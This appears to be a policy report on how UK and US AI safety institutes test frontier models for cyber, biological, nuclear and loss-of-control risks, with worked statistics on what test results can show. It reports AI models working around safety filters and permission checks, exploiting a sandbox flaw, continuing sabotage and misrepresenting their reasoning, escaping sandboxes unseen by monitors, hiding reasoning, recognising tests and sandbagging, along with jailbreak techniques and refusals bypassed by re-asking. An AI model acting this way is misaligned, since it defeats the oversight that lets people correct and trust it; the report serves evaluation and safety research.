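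| Internal activations or weights | Signs that the model is hiding an ability or an aim | Whether the testers have read those signs correctly | Both institutes can get the weights of models that anyone can download |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 shows why testers need to know which version they have. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, has fewer. A "helpful-only" version with no safeguards also existed during training. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but it gives outside testers versions trained to avoid harm, versions without that training, or both.

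Tests of Fable 5.1 would show what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from it, and tests of the helpful-only version would show what they could get if every safeguard failed. A threat model needs both, because a reassuring result that depends on safeguards can't be relied on once somebody finds a way round them.

Access to the right version of a model doesn't make up for a weak test, though. Anthropic ran the helpful-only version on a simulated influence campaign, and it scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and the test was too easy to distinguish between strong models. Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

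Reasoning traces are the notes that many models write while working on a problem, before they give an answer. If a model crosses the mock hospital network from the earlier example, its traces might show that it found a flaw and worked out how to exploit it, or that it found an administrator's password in a file the test's builders had left behind. The score would be the same in both cases, but only the first would suggest that the model could be a threat to a real hospital.

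Reasoning traces may become less useful as models improve. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A trace that shows cheating is still good evidence of cheating, but a trace that shows none is weaker evidence of honest work than it would be from a model that couldn't control what it writes there.

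Seeing a filter's scores saves a red team time. A filter typically scores each exchange for how dangerous it looks and blocks it if the score is above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and two versions of a request score 0.95 and 0.55, both are blocked, but a tester who sees the scores can keep working on the one that nearly got through. This helps an institute find more gaps in a week. Because criminals don't see the scores, though, a successful attack proves that a gap exists without showing how quickly a criminal would find it.

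UK AISI's red team has also attacked the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, and AISI published early lessons from this work in July 2026. Ordinary customers can't test such monitors properly because they can't see what the monitors flag.

Further training can undo a safety measure that looked effective in testing. In October 2026 UK AISI studied protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering removed the harmful abilities without much damage to the rest, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model a little more on new data. Testers who could only put questions to the models would have missed this second result. UK AISI could test for both because these were open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

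A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text, and its weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic analysed Mythos 5.1's internals to help judge how far it could trust its own tests of the model's behaviour. An institute without the same access has to accept the company's interpretation of those internals. The institutes' announcements do not mention access for further training, or access to activations or weights, for any of the leading closed models. Google DeepMind has promised to share its "proprietary models", but it is unclear whether that includes any of these kinds of access.

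### Inspect, the shared testing software

UK AISI publishes much of the software it uses for testing. The main program, Inspect, has been free for anyone to use since April 2024. A test in Inspect combines a set of problems, a procedure for presenting them to the model, and a method of scoring the results. The procedure might give the model tools, such as a command line, or let it have a long conversation. Another AI model can do the scoring. Inspect records each step so a person can later check how the model got its score.

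AISI added dozens of ready-made tests to it in November 2024, and a toolkit for running AI agents in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) in August 2025. The institute's later tools help people read the very long records that agents produce.

Shared testing software partly makes up for limited access. If a developer and both institutes run the same test with the same settings, a difference in their scores probably comes from the model version or its safeguards rather than from the test code. A developer can also run an institute's test on a version it won't share outside the company, then send the institute the records.

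That arrangement has two drawbacks. The institute has to trust that the developer ran the test as intended and sent all the records, and the developer gets to see the questions. The developer might later train a model on them, perhaps by accident if they end up on a website it collects text from. The model would then do well on the test without being any better at the real task. To keep a test informative, an institute has to keep some of the questions private, so it needs access to the model to run them itself.

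### How long testers have

In late 2024, the British and American institutes published joint reports on two models after the developers had released them. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their report four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes' report followed on 18 December. The institutes had tested both models before release, so they could have shared their findings with the developers by then, but the public had to wait for the reports.

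System cards don't necessarily show how long testers have access. In its general description of outside testing for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains which versions testers receive and how their findings contribute to its release decision, but not how long they have. The US government has published one time limit. Under Executive Order 14409, it can ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models with advanced cyber abilities before selected partners receive them (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

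Setup and reporting can take up much of the time an institute has with a model. Suppose an institute has a model for ten days. Its testers spend four days connecting the model to the mock hospital network and improving their prompts, and two days reading the records and writing a report. That leaves four days for the tests. Each attempt to cross the network takes eight hours, and the developer allows 25 attempts at a time. If the tests run day and night, the testers can make 75 attempts a day, or 300 in all.

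Evaluators could give the model longer on each attempt. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need to let recent models read and write a lot of text to understand their cyber abilities. But if each attempt takes sixteen hours instead of eight, there is time for only 150 attempts. In a short test, evaluators therefore have to choose between measuring the most a model can do and measuring how reliably it can do it.

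### What a clean record proves

Suppose the model fails to cross the network in all 300 attempts. This is good news, but it doesn't show that the model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. By convention, a result rules out a success rate with 95% confidence if that rate would produce the result less than 5% of the time. So 300 straight failures only just rule out a rate of 1%, and they can't rule out 0.9%.

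There is a shortcut for other numbers of attempts. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same calculation works for safeguards, with p as the share of harmful requests that get through.

| Tries without a single failure of the safeguards | Highest failure rate they cannot rule out |
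|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

In the earlier example, 200 gangs made 2,000 attempts a year in total, and each success did $1 million of damage. The ten-day test could not rule out a success rate just under 1%, at which the gangs would carry out almost 20 successful attacks a year and do almost $20 million of damage. With 30 days, the same testers would have 24 days for their attempts instead of four, which is enough time for 1,800 attempts. If all of them failed, the upper limit on the success rate would fall to about 0.17%.

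Some behaviour is so rare that an institute is unlikely to find it in a few days of testing. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At that rate, a tester who examined 300 outputs would have at least a 97% chance of seeing no such cases. Anthropic could find them because it had records of a huge amount of ordinary use, which is a good argument for giving institutes access to the results of a developer's monitoring as well as to the model.

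The rule of three also assumes that the tries are independent, and they often aren't. If testers write 30 harmful requests and send each one ten times, they have 300 tries but perhaps little more information than 30 would give. The failure rate could then be as high as 10%. UK AISI has published a statistical method, HiBayES, for evaluations with grouped results like these. Another of its tools, optstop, helps testers allocate limited computing power by continuing tests where the results are still uncertain and stopping them where the results are clear.

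No statistical method can make the testers' requests resemble an attacker's, however. Criminals search for wording that works instead of picking requests at random and giving up after one refusal, and they may share what they find. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique for finding "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests, even on the best-defended systems. A safeguard that stopped all 300 ordinary attempts may fail nearly every time against someone who has one. For such an attack, the average failure rate matters less than how long it takes somebody to find it, and a developer can't learn from a two-week test what a patient attacker would manage in six months.

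Another problem arises when the model itself is the threat, because the calculation treats failures as random and a capable model might choose when to misbehave. Anthropic tests whether its models can deliberately take an action at a very low rate. A model that could do this might act against instructions once in 100,000 tasks and pass almost any test that an institute has the resources to run.

### How much further should access go?

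The case for deeper access is strongest for problems where more tests of the same kind would not help. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. To do this, a model would have to recognise the test, and some models can infer a lot about their surroundings. UK AISI put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide its surroundings from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

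If a model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), repeating the same questions will produce more poor answers. Testers might bring out the hidden ability by training the model further and rewarding it for doing the task well. They might also see from the model's activations that it was treating the test differently from ordinary work. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise where some of the models had a hidden ability. An institute can practise these methods on open models, but it can't use the more invasive ones on a closed model without the developer's help.

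Deeper access would also let institutes check claims they now have to take on trust. If a developer argues that a model is safe because nothing in its activations suggests deception, an institute that has seen only the model's answers cannot confirm or refute the argument.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and nobody could take it back. A rival could use reasoning traces to train a competing model. Documents that explain how the safeguards work would be very useful to people trying to defeat them. Each additional organisation that holds such material is another place it could leak from.

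The institutes can't simply say that their own systems are secure. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made since and the work still to do. Anthropic reported a less serious case from outside testing of Mythos 5.1, in which the model exploited a flaw in a partner's sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Testers most need versions with reduced safeguards, but those versions make such accidents more dangerous.

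But most of these objections are to letting the material leave the company. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and still allow an institute to retrain a copy there, or to analyze the activations and take away only the results. The developer may see what the institute is testing for, so this arrangement would not suit a classified question about nuclear weapons, but that loss of secrecy seems acceptable for most cyber and biological tests. The institutes could learn nearly as much as they would from having their own copy of the weights, with much less risk of theft.

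Giving institutes more time adds little security risk, and the arithmetic shows how much it could add to their testing. The objection is commercial. If a developer waits another three weeks for an institute's results, a rival may release a similar model first, since a voluntary agreement doesn't require the rival to wait at all.

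## What have governments added on biological, chemical and nuclear threats?

Advice about building a weapon is harder to grade than a cyberattack. Testers can check whether a model has crossed a mock hospital network, but nobody can safely try out a weapon, so someone has to read the advice and judge whether it would work. For nuclear weapons, that person needs a security clearance. A developer that graded its own nuclear test might hold back a model because of an answer that looked impressive but would never work, or release one that had revealed something important in a paragraph that looked unremarkable.

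Research in biology and chemistry is more open than nuclear research, so a company can hire university scientists to grade its model's answers, but it still needs governments for intelligence about the attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) singles out governments' "deep expertise in national security areas".

### The nuclear classifier

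In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse it to help develop a weapon. The NNSA's experts worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's August 2025 account does not give either model's results.

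After a year of this, the NNSA and Anthropic started work on a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations.

The NNSA solved this by writing a list of warning signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they built the classifier from it. To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more of its own, some harmful and some harmless. Anthropic ran these artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, through the classifier and sent the results to the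 NNSA, which checked whether each prompt had the right label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it labeled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts benign. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These percentages also reveal roughly what was in the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if h is the share of prompts that were harmful:

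1 − 0.052 × h = 0.962, which gives h ≈ 0.73

About three-quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful, so a test of 300 had only around 80 harmless ones. Even if none of those 80 set off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be just under 4%, by the rule of three. Even a low rate matters because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are very rare. If ten conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations along with the nine or ten dangerous ones it catches.

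Anthropic got false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately harmful prompts, such as those from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know the classifier was running. This is a fair test of whether the classifier works outside the development set, but a weaker test of whether it would catch a weapons programme disguised as a university course.

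The government's contribution is unusually clear here because Anthropic could not have written the list of warning signs by itself. But a list that uncleared staff can read may have to leave out secret warning signs, and Anthropic has no way of finding out what is missing. Because Anthropic has no capability threshold for nuclear weapons, its work with the NNSA produced a way to watch for misuse but no rule for deciding when a model has too much nuclear knowledge to release.

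The company planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

### Can novices plan better with AI?

For biology and chemistry, the British institute started by writing more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject that experts can grade. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biology experts, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which implies a score of around 61%.

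AISI also tested people, because a model's knowledge alone does not show how much uplift it gives them. It asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and compared those who used leading AI models with a group that had only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI reported this ratio without giving the number of participants or either group's success rate.

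Those missing rates matter, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 has a different effect on the success rate at each starting point:

| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate with AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 82% |

A government would worry about the first and last rows for different reasons. Most novices in the first row still fail with AI's help, while half of those in the last could already write feasible instructions without it.

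The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another study that supports the same conclusion. In it, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks.

A trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. People with little relevant education wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some with help from a language model and others with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model's instructions sometimes matched those of an experienced teacher with a PhD, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Excellent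 instructions may add little if the person could have found adequate ones online, or if the plan's main weakness is something else.

One group in the trial planned with the model from the start. Another planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second, which is closer to the position of someone who already has a plot in mind. No group revised without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come partly from having more time to think.

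### From the page to the bench

Somebody still has to carry out a written plan, and beginners may fail at that even with good instructions.

AISI has also run internal studies, in which novices with an AI model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but they may also have been more determined. The institute's report doesn't mention a comparison group, so the studies don't show how many novices would have succeeded with the internet alone. AISI said it aimed to publish more of these results, but its blog had no post about them by late October 2026.

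In the United States, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, worked with OpenAI on a small study of the same problem. Beginners used AI to learn how to engineer bacteria to make insulin. Los Alamos designed the experiment and provided technical expertise, while OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked.

The largest public trial came from outside government. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, with some funding from the Frontier Model Forum. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to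 use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without human help on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and outside forecasters had also expected a large gap. The actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

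The AI group had better partial results. In that group, 69% of participants grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached the standard about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not have a fivefold effect in mid-2025, but it does little to rule out a 50% increase.

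### Why good plans fail

The popular explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up by doing a job. A chatbot can describe what healthy cells look like, but a beginner may need to see them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model.

Beginners are also bad at noticing when a model is wrong, and may spend a week acting on a bad answer that an expert might have caught. This could explain why, in contrast to AISI's finding, people who used the models more in the Active Site trial were no more successful at growing cells.

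In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They looked at a task that required people to choose the right materials and a suitable method before starting work at the bench. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task. This 21% success rate at the bench looks like a failure of practical skill.

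But many of those 56 people had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. If those 29 are the right comparison, the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29, or 41%, and bad choices had ruined many of the other attempts before practical skill mattered. The AI models had often given incorrect advice. AISI's automated tests had already found a related weakness in 2025. Models could retrieve the right genetic information but struggled to complete a design with it.

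This changes which stage of the threat model is hardest. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48% made workable choices, and 41% of those succeeded at the bench:

0.48 × 0.41 ≈ 0.20, or 12 people out of 60

If a better model had led all 60 to workable choices, and they had done as well at the bench as the 29 who made such choices, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. Still, it shows how a trial can find little uplift from one model and much more from its successor, with equally skilled users. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team had identified, and that they cope better with badly written prompts.

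The result of the 2025 trial would stay reassuring for years if poor manual skill was the main obstacle, but it may already have stopped being reassuring if bad advice was a large part of the problem.

A lack of laboratory skill may not offer much protection either. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn. Automation could also reduce the need for these skills. Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still had to build, stock and sometimes repair the laboratory, and Turner notes that its creators did not show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

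Threat modelers also have to consider whether an attacker could obtain specialist biological AI tools. Some developers keep the details of these tools private, partly to prevent misuse. AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, which AISI published in October 2026. If agents can do this, keeping a tool's details private is a weaker safeguard than it appears. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says that AISI's chemical and biological team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

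### What the companies did with the advice

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, before the Active Site trial produced any results. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards and security measures. Under this standard, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous conversations as they happen and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards, with exemptions for some users.

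Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives warned in June that the company's next models could give people with no scientific background significant help with biological weapons. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The company treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards its framework requires at that level, although it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

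Both companies received government advice while they were making these decisions. Anthropic had started by consulting the two institutes and later gave them regular access to its systems at various stages of development. The Los Alamos scientists could help OpenAI study what beginners do in a real laboratory instead of what a chatbot knows. But both companies presented the decision as their own, so outsiders can see that they consulted officials but not whether the officials changed anyone's mind.

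In hindsight, the safeguards may have come early. In the Active Site trial, participants with access to Claude Opus 4 without its safety classifiers completed no more of the core tasks than people with the internet. Early safeguards also have a drawback, since filters sometimes block legitimate scientists. But waiting for a trial would have taken a long time. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published an account by one of the trial's senior authors, who said that four new leading models came out while it was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. The author argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, and that new trials should run about every six months, perhaps with the institutes in charge.

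The companies' system cards have since addressed a harder question, whether models have reached the next risk threshold. Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2, which a model reaches if it can replace rare expert talent. Its recent models all count as CB-1. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged Opus 5 to be no more dangerous than Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same protections as an earlier model, Opus 4.8. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, again with some uncertainty. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "High" in biology and chemistry, not "Critical".

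The laboratory trials do not help much with this question because they tested novices. A trial for CB-2 would have to give skilled teams an AI model and see whether it could replace a specialist they lacked. The METR author expects such trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for research that has never been done, and the work could be dangerous. Governments already employ scientists with the clearances to take part or to judge the results, although they might then have to keep those results secret.

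## What have the institutes added on cyberattacks and loss of control?

Cyberattacks are easier to rehearse than biological attacks, and UK AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. It publishes many of its results, whereas the cyber threshold in US Executive Order 14409 is classified.

### How long a task can a model complete alone?

The hospital gang had nobody who could spend days working across a network. UK AISI measures a similar ability in AI models, namely how long a cyber task a model can complete without human help. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it, however long the model takes.

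AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a collection of self-contained tasks, in each of which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's successes and failures, it works out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This lets the institute compare old models with new ones, but the results understate what the new ones can do.

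In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If the length doubles every d months, it grows each year by a factor of:

2^(12/d)

The length of the tasks models can complete grows 2.8 times a year at the old rate and 5.9 times a year at the new one. Starting from 16-minute tasks, models would reach tasks that fill an eight-hour working day in about 39 months at the old rate and 23 months at the new one.

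The estimate depends on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Estimates from other data are similar. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

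Two models that UK AISI tested in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above the trend. The institute can't say how far above, because both models were near the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. A developer that set its threshold at a week of expert work could not use these tasks to show that a model was below that threshold.

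### Attacks on simulated networks

Separate tasks also can't show whether a model can keep a long attack going. To test this, UK AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which each break-in opens the way to the next. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model has to get through a corporate network of about 20 machines and steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and UK AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range corresponds to the hardest stage of the hospital attack, getting from the login to the patient records.

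After its pre-deployment evaluation of Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer version of the model. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview complicates pre-deployment evaluation. An institute's result applies to the version it tested, and the developer may keep training the model afterwards without changing its name.

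Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so these results don't establish that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5 at this attack. In the invented hospital example, the gang had a 5% chance of crossing the network and a 2% chance of completing the whole route. If a model raised the chance of crossing to 60%, the chance of completing the route would rise to 24%. It would rise to about 10% if the chance of crossing were 26%, and to about 35% if it were 88%, and all three results would be alarming.

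But these figures are for an unguarded hospital. UK AISI's ranges have had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, though the institute says it is adding defences. The tests show that models can do an intruder's work in an unmonitored network, but they are much weaker evidence of what models could do in a hospital whose staff would notice the intruder on the second day.

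### Safeguards with an expiry date

UK AISI measured the four-to-seven-month gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the older closed model that performed most like each new open one. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the separate tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of four months. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI trusts the second comparison less because there were few networks. In July, AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American closed models.

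Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't ban users, repair filters or withdraw the copies, just as it couldn't if the weights were stolen. Refusals trained into the model are also often easy to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

In the earlier example with 200 gangs, a developer's safeguards kept 60% of them from getting help and prevented $30 million of damage a year, or $2.5 million a month. If an equally capable open model appears after four months and all the gangs denied help switch to it, the safeguards will have prevented $10 million of damage in total. If the open model takes seven months, the total will be $17.5 million. With the old gap of six to ten months, it would have been $15 million to $25 million.

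A threat model that relies on a developer's safeguards therefore needs an expiry date. The safeguards still give hospitals time to fix their networks with the help of the best closed models, and each new closed model's safeguards start another such period. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months would limit attackers to models that can handle tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the best closed models can. But a developer's argument that "the model is dangerous, and our filters deal with it" holds for only a few months, and the developer can't learn from its own tests when that period will end.

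Price also matters, because a gang can make more attempts when each one costs less. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so its lower price helps only with attacks it can carry out.

UK AISI warns that the four-to-seven-month gap may not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two models were unusually large advances, which developers of open models may take longer to copy.

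### Loss of control, one ability at a time

Testers cannot safely stage an entire loss-of-control disaster, so they divide it into abilities they can examine separately. For example, to spread beyond its developer's control, a model would have to obtain a copy of its weights, find a computer to run them on, pay for that computer and keep people from switching it off. Testers can set tasks like these in a sandbox without letting the model do any of them for real.

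RepliBench, which UK AISI published in spring 2025, was an early example of this approach. It is a set of tests for AI systems' emerging abilities to replicate themselves. Like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, such tests can give early warning.

When the model itself is the actor, the threat depends on more than its abilities, so UK AISI also tests whether models would act against instructions and whether anyone would notice.

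| Question | UK AISI's work |
|---|---|
| Could the model copy itself? | RepliBench, 2025 |
| Could it break out of a sandbox? | SandboxEscapeBench, March 2026 |
| Would it sabotage research into AI safety? | Tests of recent models, April 2026 |
| Would it attack people outside its task? | Simulated cyber challenges, September and October 2026 |
| Would a monitor catch it? | Study of trends in monitoring, December 2026 |

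Unlike cyber ability, willingness to sabotage doesn't follow a smooth trend from one model to the next. In the sabotage tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6 and was more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. An institute can't assume the next model will behave as well as the last, so it has to test each one.

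### Can people still see what a model is doing?

In May 2026 UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. Oversight includes auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The study drew on interviews with 25 experts from developers, governments, non-profits and universities. It looked at four places where people can see what a system is doing: its internal activations, reasoning traces, actions, and messages to other AI systems.

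The researchers found more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. One is a new design in which models reason entirely in their internal numbers, which would remove written reasoning, the most readable of the four. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will replace current ones, and about the value of "honeypots", staged opportunities for a model to misbehave. If a model can recognise a honeypot, its good behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that existing techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last. Writing in a personal capacity, Taylor called current oversight "pretty decent" but thought that people might be "playing on easy-mode".

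By December the institute had more evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Some of their results appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. If a model can do that much without writing, a monitor that reads reasoning traces sees less of its reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

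Another experiment told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off got out unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it got out unnoticed in about:

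0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

The higher figure fits a threat model in which someone has trained away the model's refusals, though 16% is a better estimate for the model as tested. Both figures come from a deliberately weak sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### What happens when a model suspects a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-deployment evaluation in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including when it has a chance not to. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

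Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects an alignment test, and misbehaves in 10% of other tasks. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs, the testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4%:

0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004

A clean record is also much weaker evidence if the model often suspects it is being tested. Normally, 300 runs without misbehaviour would rule out a rate above 1%. But if the model suspected a test in 288 of them, only the other 12 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 12 clean runs can't rule out a rate of 22%. Testers would need about 7,500 runs to rule out a rate above 1%, and more if the model suspected tests more often.

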